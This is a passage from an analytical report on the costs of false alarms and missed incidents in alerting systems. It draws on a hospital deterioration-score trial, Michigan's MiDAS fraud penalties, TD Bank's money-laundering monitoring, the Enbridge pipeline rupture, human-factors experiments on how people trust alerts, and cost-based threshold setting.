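| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | about 9% shorter (7% to 10%) |

Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% cut in length of stay, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and the two averages both correspond to a cut of about 9%. Cardiac arrests and 30-day readmissions did not differ significantly.

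NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians, calculates from the raw death rates, 0.55% and 0.95%, that showing the score for 250 patients would prevent one death. The adjusted figures are more reliable, because the usual-care group happened to have more intensive-care units (12 against 9). Applied to the usual-care rates, they give three to four fewer deaths per 1,000 stays and about as many extra intensive-care transfers. Even if every extra transfer had been unnecessary, one more transfer for each death prevented would be a very good exchange. Rossetti and colleagues think many of the extra transfers were useful, because patients reached intensive care while treatment could still change the outcome.

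As the 2024 paper describes the analysis, it followed each patient only until the first bad event, so someone who went to intensive care and then died there was counted as a transfer rather than a death. CONCERN units transferred more patients, so some of the apparent reduction in deaths may be deaths that were counted as transfers. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since nearly all of the extra transferred patients would have had to die.

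Patients also moved between units during their stays, so the team dropped a planned comparison of units and analysed individual patients instead, as Rossetti (2025) explains in the *Nature Medicine* version of *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. For deaths and the other events, the team counted each patient under the kind of unit where they had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This is a sensible way to handle transfers, but it weakens the protection of randomisation because staff move patients for reasons related to how ill they are.

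Reviewing a CONCERN score also took very little effort. The score was an icon on the patient list that nurses and physicians already opened when they logged in. It didn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals didn't change their rules for calling for help. A false red score might lead to a glance and perhaps a walk to the bedside. The result can't be carried over to a system that sounds an alarm or orders treatment, and NEJM Journal Watch notes that warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results.

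The number of available beds is the other limit. *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, Liu's article in a physicians' newsletter, praises the trial but advises hospitals to add intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system. If a unit is full, an extra transfer delays another patient, and estimates of the harm from false alarms may leave out that delay.

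### MiDAS: penalties without review

In finance, needless action often means freezing an innocent customer's account or accusing someone of fraud. A customer with a frozen account can't pay rent or wages, and may not learn why, because US law forbids banks from revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Michigan's unemployment agency provides the best-documented example of false accusations, because the state later reviewed them.

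From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the MiDAS program to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. The errors the agency later described came from simple calculations on wage records, and the program was not modern AI. For most of the accused, it issued the finding without staff review. Government Technology reports that the program worked through claims from as far back as 2007.

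The agency published the outcome of its full review in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(An often-quoted figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.)

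Treated as alerts, the computer's findings had a PPV of 15%, close to the hypothetical system's 14%. That is ordinary for an alert that an investigator will check, but the agency attached penalties to these findings.

Findings that passed through an investigator were right more often, with a PPV of 56%. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the cases that the program referred to them may have been different to begin with. The review also left out 4,955 cases that people had already appealed. Even with an investigator involved, the agency had to reverse nearly 10,000 findings, so adding a person reduced the harm but left much of it in place.

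The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for reversals among the cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a woman might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. Phoning claimants before penalizing them would have cost very little by comparison.

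Many of the reversals were also wrong diagnoses rather than false alarms. According to the full review, most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had correctly detected a problem with the payment but misidentified the cause. This mattered a great deal to claimants, because the agency can ask for an honest overpayment back, whereas a fraud finding brings a penalty and an accusation.

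The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the accusations forced many people to pay restitution and that the state later awarded a $78 million contract to replace the system. The refunds leave out much of the harm. In the interim report, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. It owed none in the rest, often because it had never collected the penalty, but those claimants had still spent up to several years with a fraud finding against them.

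The same agency later made the opposite error. State auditors concluded in December 2023 that it had fallen short in catching fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic and had wrongly paid dead people, according to WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024). An agency can make both errors at high rates, and reducing false accusations does not by itself catch more fraud.

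### TD Bank: saving money on alerts

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, shows how expensive missed incidents can become. In October 2024 it became the first bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a law-firm blog, puts its total penalties at about $3.09 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice found that between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring, a gap that three money-laundering networks exploited.

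Most of those transactions were legitimate. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank wilfully failed to report. That crime harmed people outside the bank, including possible victims of human trafficking in some of the cases.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that TD Bank managers in charge of money-laundering controls listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments. In 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the global head of the programme responded in part by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the order's other findings.

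The bank used scenarios, fixed rules that raise an alert when transactions fit a pattern. FinCEN describes several occasions on which the expected number of alerts decided what the bank would look for:

- Managers discussing transactions with high-risk countries approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could remove countries from the list but not add any.
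- A later review found that covering all the high-risk countries in the cash-machine scenarios would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. Staff proposed updating the list while changing another setting to bring the number of alerts back down.
- In 2020 the bank dropped a plan to add Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to some terrorist-financing scenarios because it would produce too many alerts. A replacement scenario took until February 2023.

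Meanwhile, the bank monitored Zelle with scenarios designed for wire transfers. One required incoming transfers of at least $10,000 within five business days, although Zelle limited payments to $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days. The bank expected only a handful of alerts a month from these scenarios, so they might look excellent in a report of false-positive rates.

Losses sometimes continued after detection. Between 2018 and 2021, customers received more than $5 billion after staff had asked the bank to close their accounts but before it did so. In October 2018, staff asked the bank to close one brokerage's accounts after identifying over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity, but the bank didn't close them until July 2019.

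Closing an account is a drastic response to a suspicion, and FinCEN points out that a bank may be able to monitor the account more closely or restrict certain services instead. These partial measures change both the harm from acting unnecessarily and the harm from responding late. A temporary limit on foreign transfers harms an innocent customer much less than a closed account does, so the bank can justify imposing it earlier and on weaker evidence.

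### Enbridge: seventeen hours of alarms

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The operator was Enbridge, a Canadian company, and staff in its Edmonton control room took more than 17 hours to discover the rupture. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs what they saw and said.

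The pipe broke at 17:58, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once: one for an invalid pressure reading, one for low pressure at the Marshall pumping station, and one for that station's automatic shutdown. Within five minutes the operator had also received a severe leak alarm, which was correct, from software that compared the oil entering and leaving the line. The software used a hydraulic model of the pipeline and, like MiDAS, was not modern AI.

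An analyst who specialised in the leak software attributed the alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour in a line that isn't completely full. Column separation often occurs when operators start or stop a line, and it sets off leak alarms. But a rupture also empties part of the pipe, so the software displays the same sign for both. The leak alarm then cleared by itself, as it always did once the oil stopped moving, and the operators stopped worrying.

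The next shift restarted the line at 04:04. Leak alarms returned within minutes, and pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. Enbridge's procedure required them to shut down if they couldn't resolve column separation within ten minutes. The shift lead instead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the line, and they pumped for about an hour. The operator was pumping in nearly 400,000 gallons of oil an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only about 71,000 gallons. He told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

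After the shutdown, the leak analyst told the shift lead that the alarm was "false", because the software was unreliable during column separation. A supervisor approved a second attempt, which lasted another half hour. On the following shift, a regional manager declined to send anyone to walk the line, reasoning that somebody would have seen or smelled a rupture and phoned. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since 21:25 the previous evening. The manager had just agreed to a third start when a gas-company worker rang to report oil in a creek.

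About 843,000 gallons escaped, 81% of them during the hour and a half of pumping. The line was shut for most of the 17 hours, and the delay did so much damage mainly because staff pumped more oil during it. Around 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By October 2011 Enbridge had put the clean-up cost at $767 million.

A needless shutdown would have been far cheaper. Enbridge reported $13.2 million in lost revenue from the accident, which kept the line out of service for at least five weeks, until September. That is at most about $360,000 a day, not counting losses to refineries and other customers. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, said that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. Even if Enbridge stopped the line for a full day after each of 100 alarms, it would lose about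 $36 million, less than a twentieth of the cost of the Marshall clean-up.

That comparison depends on the cost of a miss, which varies widely. In 1991 another Enbridge line spilled twice as much oil in Minnesota, after staff blamed column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for over an hour. The reported clean-up cost was $7.5 million. At that price, a hundred day-long shutdowns would cost the company more than they saved it, at least in money. A sensible operator would use a range of spill costs and, more usefully, shorten the check. Sending someone to look at the ground near Marshall would have taken a few hours, and the line had already been idle overnight as planned.

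Enbridge had already reached roughly this conclusion. It adopted the ten-minute rule after the 1991 spill so that staff wouldn't have to weigh the costs mid-shift. The rule failed in 2010 because staff attributed the alarms to column separation, which seemed to make the rule inapplicable. The NTSB found that leak alarms attributed to column separation were rare on this line, with three in the previous year and none near Marshall, where the land is almost flat. The operators could have checked both facts on their own screens.

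### Why organisations count false alarms and overlook misses

When a false alarm occurs, the system logs it, and the hours an analyst spends closing it appear in the budget. A miss leaves no such record, and the resulting harm may fall on a different department or on somebody outside the organisation. Managers at TD Bank had an estimate of how many extra alerts a longer list of countries would generate, but no comparable figure for the laundering the bank would fail to notice.

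Staff can also take a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is wrong. The NTSB concluded that Enbridge's control room staff took the lack of calls from Marshall to mean there was no leak, though they had not asked anyone there.

MiDAS complicates this explanation, because its false alarms also went uncounted. Investigators did not review most of the findings, so no one recorded which were false, and claimants bore the cost. The agency learned the error rate only when it reopened the cases. Organisations notice false alarms mainly when they pay their own staff to check them. If they also automate the response, false alarms can become as hard to detect as missed incidents.

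The bias can make a bad decision look like a saving. Suppose a manager in the invented example raises the threshold, cutting false alarms from 495 to 200 a week but increasing misses from 20 to 35. Analysts review 310 fewer alerts, saving $6,200, and take about 30 fewer needless actions, saving roughly $30,000. The 15 additional misses cost $150,000. The manager sees the $6,200 in next month's payroll but may never see the loss from the misses.

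An organisation can correct for some of this by reporting the estimated number and cost of misses alongside the false alarms. It can base the estimate on follow-up of unflagged cases during validation. The estimate will be uncertain, but leaving it out amounts to estimating zero. Recording how each real incident came to light also helps. At TD Bank, an employee spotted possible human trafficking that no automated alert had flagged, and the bank began to report a $300 million Ponzi scheme only after police or prosecutors asked about it. If outsiders, or employees by chance, keep finding incidents before the system does, the true number of misses is probably higher than the estimate.

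## Predicting how analysts respond to false alarms and misses

People learn how often a system is wrong and adjust how carefully they review its alerts, but the cost estimates above assume that their care stays constant. A nurse who has seen forty false sepsis alerts may respond more slowly to the next one, and an operator whose alarm panel has never failed may stop checking the gauges. An organisation needs some idea of these adjustments before it sets the alert threshold, because they change how many incidents get caught.

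### What a rational analyst would do

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance and analysed how a rational person would respond to a warning. Meyer treated responding to an alert and responding to silence as separate decisions, which the prices in the invented example can illustrate.

The chance that an alert is real is the PPV, 14%, and a missed incident costs $10,000, so ignoring an alert costs about $1,400 on average. Reviewing it costs $20, plus about $86 for the needless action that sometimes follows, so the analyst should review it. This comparison does not use the NPV.

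The chance that an unflagged case is an incident is 1 − NPV, about 1 in 470, so leaving it alone costs about $21 on average. Opening it costs at least $20, and more if the analyst then acts needlessly. The analyst therefore gains almost nothing by opening it, and the PPV does not affect this comparison.

False alarms lower the PPV, so they should weaken compliance, and misses lower the NPV, so they should weaken reliance. The table shows what happens when either error doubles.

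| Invented example, 1% base rate | PPV | Unflagged cases per miss | Average cost of leaving an unflagged case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As it stands | 14% | about 470 | $21 |
| False alarms doubled to 990 | 7% | about 450 | $22 |
| Misses doubled to 40 | 11% | about 240 | $42 |

The separation isn't perfect, because extra misses also lower the PPV somewhat. Each miss removes a true alert, so a rational analyst might comply slightly less with a system that misses more. Extra false alarms leave the value of a silence almost unchanged, so misses should be more likely than false alarms to affect both responses. Several experiments have found the reverse, with false alarms affecting how people respond to silences as well as alerts.

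### Experiments in which false alarms weakened both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The students pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the trials. One group had no aid, another had an aid that was always right, and the other two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. Students knew which kind of error to expect.

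| Aid | Time to respond to a true alert | Agreed with correct alerts | Agreed with correct silences | Agreed when the aid was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 0.41 s | 96% | 93% | |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 s | 93% | 92% | 35% |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 s | 100% | 82% | 5% |

Students using the miss-prone aid behaved as Meyer's argument predicts. They responded to its rare alerts at once and otherwise watched the gauge themselves, catching nearly every failure the aid missed. Students using the other aid took longer to respond to a true alert than unaided students took to notice the same kind of failure (0.91 seconds).

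Dixon and colleagues measured steering error in each trial before any failure or alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no reason to look at the gauge during this period, because that aid never missed a failure. Surprisingly, their steering error averaged 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 in the other two groups, so they were evidently watching the gauge anyway. The evidence that they relied less on the aid comes from their steering, because when the aid was correctly silent, they accepted its silence about as often as students with the perfect aid.

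*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that recorded where 39 student pilots looked as they flew a simulated drone, searched for ground targets and watched for ten equipment failures. One aid made three false alarms and one miss, and another made three misses and one false alarm. When pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. When they were busy inspecting a target, they caught 42% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 58% with the miss-prone aid, compared with 92% with no aid. After an alert, pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges if their aid was prone to false alarms, and 4 seconds if it was prone to misses. They then spent several more seconds checking the gauges before they responded.

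Both kinds of error also changed what pilots did while the aid was silent. They spent 6% of their looking time on the gauges with a perfect aid, 11% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 19% with the miss-prone one, compared with 13% with no aid. The false-alarm-prone aid therefore saved pilots almost no time watching the gauges, though it caught nearly all the failures. With only ten failures per pilot, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the delay after alerts is large and matches the slower responses that Dixon and colleagues found.

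### A test with both kinds of error at once

Each of Dixon's aids made many errors of one kind and none of the other, which is rare in real systems. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used aids that made both kinds. They showed 60 students blurred grids of nine digits and asked whether each grid contained a 3, which counted as a threat. A red cue (threat) or green cue (no threat) appeared before each grid, and the students were told after each answer whether they were right. In two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%. In the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was either 75% or 95%.

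The team measured how far each cue shifted a student's willingness to report a threat. Signal detection theory describes that willingness with a cutoff, *c*:

*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate))

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a lower *c* means a readier "threat". The students also worked through some blocks without cues, which supplied a baseline:

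Compliance = *c*(no cue given) − *c*(red cue)

Reliance = *c*(green cue) − *c*(no cue given)

A score of zero means the cue made no difference. Changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance, but changing the PPV clearly affected reliance. Students relied on the green cue when the PPV was 95% and ignored it when the PPV was 75%, though the green cue was right 90% of the time in both groups.

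*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same asymmetry in response times, but not in how confident people said they were. The two papers probably describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Each group had only about 15 students, so a modest effect of misses on compliance could have gone undetected.

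Students in every group relied on the cues too little. They would have scored better by following every cue and ignoring the images. Hospitals and grid operators worry most about the opposite problem, over-reliance. The cues were also right far more often than the invented system's alerts.

### Why false alarms might spill over

One explanation is that analysts notice most false alarms but few misses, so false alarms could shape their opinion of the whole system, even when it gives no alert. Dixon and colleagues suggest this, and also that alerts interrupt people. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times in 80 trials and the miss-prone aid eight times, so the interruptions may have caused some of the poor steering. A third explanation is that students looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alert faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because those students ended up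 slower, but someone who distrusts an aid could look early and still check again after the alert.

Wiczorek and colleagues found some evidence against the visibility explanation. The asymmetry persisted even though their cues appeared on every aided trial and students heard about every error. They suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any loss of confidence makes them less willing to accept an all-clear.

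The newest experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid, and made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's argument predicts.

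These results conflict less than they seem to. Jackson compared compliance and reliance under two faulty aids. The comparison shows that misses damage reliance more than false alarms do, but false alarms could still do some damage. The eye movements in the 2005 drone flights fit that reading. Participants watched the gauges most with the miss-prone aid, less with the false-alarm-prone aid and least with the perfect one. A buyer can be fairly confident about the direct effects. An effect of false alarms on reliance is plausible, but its size and cause are unsettled.

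### Evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect

The *cry wolf effect* is the tendency to respond late or not at all to true alerts after many false ones. The experiments above produced this effect, but others with many false alarms found little sign of it.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots steer while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. Twelve pilots used an alert that made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another twelve used one that made four false alarms for every miss. The second group was about a second slower in some conditions, but it was much better at telling conflicts from safe passes and steered more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement, and they warned against extending it to systems with a PPV much lower than the roughly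 70% in their study, which is five times the invented system's.

How people respond to alarms also depends on how long a check takes. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 60 students steered a virtual mining drill and could switch screens to see whether a cart was full. An automated aid sounded a tone when it detected a full cart, with a hit rate between 67% and 91% and a false-alarm rate between 3% and 15%, depending on the group. Students answered about 97% of the tones whichever aid they had. This was sensible, because a full cart earned as much as 33 seconds of drilling and an unnecessary check took only a moment. They also made about as many unprompted checks with the aid that missed a third of full carts as with the one that missed a tenth. Nobody told them about individual misses, so they may not have known about them.

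The best evidence from real work comes from air traffic control. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts that warned controllers of two aircraft getting too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at the centres with the highest false-alert rates left more alerts unanswered, but the team found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. Both should have happened if controllers had been responding to a reputation for false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference account of the study, adds that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

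Air traffic controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Watching the radar is their main job, so they have usually assessed the situation before an alert and lose nothing by dismissing a false one. A ward nurse with six patients and no view of the other rooms is much less able to dismiss alerts safely. But when a conflict was hard to picture from the radar tracks, even controllers complied less with alerts and relied more on the absence of an alert to mean that there was no conflict.

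An unanswered alert is poor evidence that false alarms have made people careless. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many of those alerts were very brief. To find out whether false alarms have made its analysts careless, an organisation has to look at true alerts separately and check how long analysts took to respond to each one.

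Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do the most damage when analysts are busy, have no other view of the case, and checking takes a lot of time or effort. The share of false alerts may also matter, but the air-traffic study can't show whether it does for a system like the invented one, because even the worst centre had a PPV of about 42%.

### Probability matching

When alerts are unreliable, some people answer roughly the share they expect to be real. Psychologists call this *probability matching* and know it well from guessing games, where people who learn that a light comes on 75% of the time predict it on about 75% of turns. They are right on about 62.5% of turns, but would be right on 75% if they predicted the light every time.

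Matching can be very expensive with alerts. In the invented example, an analyst who opened a random 14% of the 575 alerts would open 80, of which only about 11 would be real. The analyst would save about $53,000 in reviews and needless actions but leave the other 69 detected incidents unanswered, at a cost of $690,000.

Matching is easy to confuse with good work. If 14% of alerts are real, an analyst who matches acts on 14% of them, and so does an analyst who checks every alert and never makes a mistake. The difference is whether the alerts they act on are the real ones. Dixon's students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 67% of its alerts, when 56% were real. Based on those totals alone, they might have been matching, but they accepted 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones, so they must have been looking at the gauge.

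### How silence leads readers to miss cancers

A screening aid for mammograms (breast X-rays) marks areas that may contain a tumour. The reader, a radiologist or other trained specialist, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The aid is meant to point out areas a reader might overlook, so its designers did not intend readers to treat an unmarked film as free of tumours.

A British trial of one such aid with 50 readers found no significant effect on average accuracy. The trial included few cancers that the aid had failed to mark, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty were cancers, and the aid had marked only ten of them correctly. Twenty readers from the trial judged the set with the aid's marks. When they missed far more cancers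 than expected, the team gave the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers.

| What the aid had done | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible to anyone. After six senior readers reviewed the films, the team excluded six such cases. The figures for the remaining unmarked cancers were then 33% with the aid and 54% without it. Readers did slightly better on normal cases with the aid, recalling 10% of them compared with 14% without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

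The team could not randomly assign readers to the two conditions, so the groups may have differed in skill. The aided readers also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers. Even if a difference between the groups caused that whole nine-point gap, about 12 to 16 points would remain unexplained for the unmarked cancers. Lower skill is also an unlikely explanation because the aided group had twice as many radiologists (12 against 6). A bigger limitation is that only five unmarked cancers remained after the exclusions, in a set where the aid failed on two-thirds of cancers. It had missed about a third in the trial, and readers already had expectations of it. The experiment shows that the absence of a mark can mislead experts, but it can't be used to estimate how many cancers a hospital's readers will miss for this reason.

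Many readers did not notice that the aid had become worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Analysts can't reduce their reliance in response to misses they don't know about.

Carelessness is the obvious explanation, but there are others. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe three ways in which silence could lead to an omission error:

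- The reader stops searching sooner. The aid in the British trial placed about two marks on a typical case, so a film with none really was more likely to be normal, and time spent on false marks left less for the rest.
- The reader sees a doubtful feature and takes the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it, although the aid was meant only to help find features.
- The reader becomes less willing to recall a patient without a mark. A clinic can handle only so many recalls, and if the aid prompts more of them, readers may compensate by letting borderline unmarked cases go.

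All three can happen to someone who distrusts the aid, and the first and third can be reasonable responses to its overall record. The three need different remedies. Making readers record an opinion before they see the marks might prevent the second, but it would do nothing about the third and could worsen the first by taking up time.

Later work has repeated the basic result. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching mammograms in which cancer was rare missed fewer cancers when the aid's mark was correct, but missed many when it was wrong or absent. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe earlier studies in which both misses and false alarms rose when the aid failed. A wrong mark can also lead people to accept a false diagnosis, which has different causes from the misses that occur when the aid marks nothing.

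### What to expect from each kind of system

A system can belong to more than one row of the table below. In most of the laboratory tasks, about half of all cases were real incidents, so an aid that raised many false alarms also raised many true ones, and an aid that often missed incidents was unreliable when it raised no alert. Most of the invented system's alerts are false, but it is almost always correct when it raises no alert, so its analysts will probably answer alerts slowly and leave unflagged cases alone. The spill-over seen in the laboratory might lead them to check more of those cases, but nearly every check would find nothing, so the habit is unlikely to last.

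| System | Expected behaviour | Visible sign | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prone to false alarms | Analysts answer alerts late, double-check them or skip some, mostly when busy. They may also keep watching unflagged cases. | True alerts wait longer, especially on busy shifts. Analysts close alerts without opening the record. | Good in the laboratory for slow responses under load, but Wickens and colleagues found no such delay among air traffic controllers. Mixed for the extra watching. |
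| Prone to misses | Analysts answer alerts promptly and watch the raw data themselves, at the expense of other work. | Analysts open many unflagged cases and find incidents with no alert. Other tasks fall behind. | Fairly consistent where people knew that the aid would miss incidents. Where they got no word of misses, Zuniga and colleagues saw no adjustment. |
| Rarely wrong | Analysts seldom look at unflagged cases and want stronger evidence before acting without an alert. This is often sensible, but they overlook what the system misses. | Unprompted checks become rare. Misses come to light through later harm or reports from outsiders. | Good that it happens: Skitka's students and the mammogram readers both did it. Weak on how much harm it causes in routine work. |

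## Setting the alert threshold

A buyer can usually choose the score at which a system raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more incidents and produces more false alarms. If the scores are reliable probabilities, the buyer can calculate the best threshold from how much harm a missed incident does compared with a false alarm. In practice the scores often aren't probabilities, the harm varies from case to case, and analysts don't act on every alert.

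### The cost rule

Take a case with probability *p* of being a real incident. An alert turns out to be false with probability 1 − *p*, and then costs C_FP, the cost of a false alarm. Silence turns out to be a miss with probability *p*, and then costs C_FN, the extra cost of a miss. The alert is the cheaper choice on average when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

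Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any yes-or-no classification. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the system should flag even cases that are 95% likely to be normal. In the invented example used earlier, a false alarm costs about $120 on average, including the occasional needless action, and a miss costs about $10,000, so the threshold is only 1.2%. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already accounts for it.

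C_FN is the extra cost of missing an incident, since an incident that staff catch still costs something. If a patient's sepsis costs 5 to treat when caught early and 25 when caught late, C_FN is 20. Elkan shows how easily people set such costs wrongly, using the cost table published with a well-known German credit dataset. The table lists a cost of 0 for refusing a loan to someone who would have defaulted, and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid. The bank's cash position is the same in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. Elkan advises measuring every outcome from the position just before the decision.

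Managers can also work backwards from a threshold to the trade-off it implies between false alarms and misses. A team that acts only on cases scored above 70% is behaving as though a false alarm were more than twice as bad as a miss. Few hospitals or banks would agree to that if asked.

### When the scores are not calibrated

If cases scored 5% are real only 1% of the time, a threshold of 4.8% will produce many alerts that aren't worth reviewing. If cases scored 5% are real 20% of the time, the same threshold will leave out lower-scored cases that are well worth reviewing.

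The buyer can correct the scores using local cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a score has to be accurate only at the threshold; elsewhere, it only has to put cases in the right order. Alternatively, the buyer can skip this calibration, add up the cost of errors on past cases at each possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple models that usually rank cases correctly but tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The buyer has to repeat the search whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated scores the buyer only has to recalculate the threshold.

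A score that is calibrated at one site can be wrong at another. Elkan gives a correction for a change in base rate, which is simplest in odds, *p* / (1 − *p*):

New odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

At the second site in the invented example, where the base rate is 0.2% instead of 1%, a case scored 4.8% has only about a 1% chance of being real. To alert when the true chance is 4.8%, that site would have to set its threshold at a score of about 20%. This correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and the sepsis results from four US health systems show that this assumption can fail badly.

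A calibrated score can still be wrong about individual cases, which *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) treats as a separate problem from calibration. For example, half of the cases scored 5% might have a true risk of 1% and the other half 9%. The score is right on average, but a threshold of 4.8% would flag all of them when only the riskier half is worth an alert. Separating the two halves takes a better model or more data on each case, because any threshold treats cases with the same score alike.

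Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the cost rule to network security. They treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%, and simulate three thresholds for escalating alerts on a public set of network records. The first is a raw score of 50%. The second is a raw score of 70%, to represent analysts who act only when the system looks confident. The third is the 9.1% threshold applied to calibrated scores, which cut the weighted total of errors by orders of magnitude.

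No analysts took part, and the simulation changed the threshold and the calibration together, so we can't tell how much calibration contributed. Much of the gain probably came from the lower threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir also add a safety rule that escalates any case scored between 45% and 55%, because those predictions are uncertain. At a threshold of 9.1%, the rule has no effect, since the system already escalates these cases.

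### When costs vary by case

Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudster gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it, so the threshold depends on the size of the payment.

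| Payment | Refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| $10 | 40% |
| $50 | 23% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $5,000 | 2.3% |

If a bank used a single threshold for all payments, it would block too many small legitimate purchases or miss too many large frauds. Because it knows the amount of each payment, it can calculate a threshold for each one. A pipeline operator can't estimate the cost of every leak in advance, but it can divide the line into sections and set a lower threshold where the pipe crosses a wetland.

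### Comparing two settings

Many suppliers offer a few fixed settings. Suppose the hypothetical system has two, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Invented example, one week | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| True alerts | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
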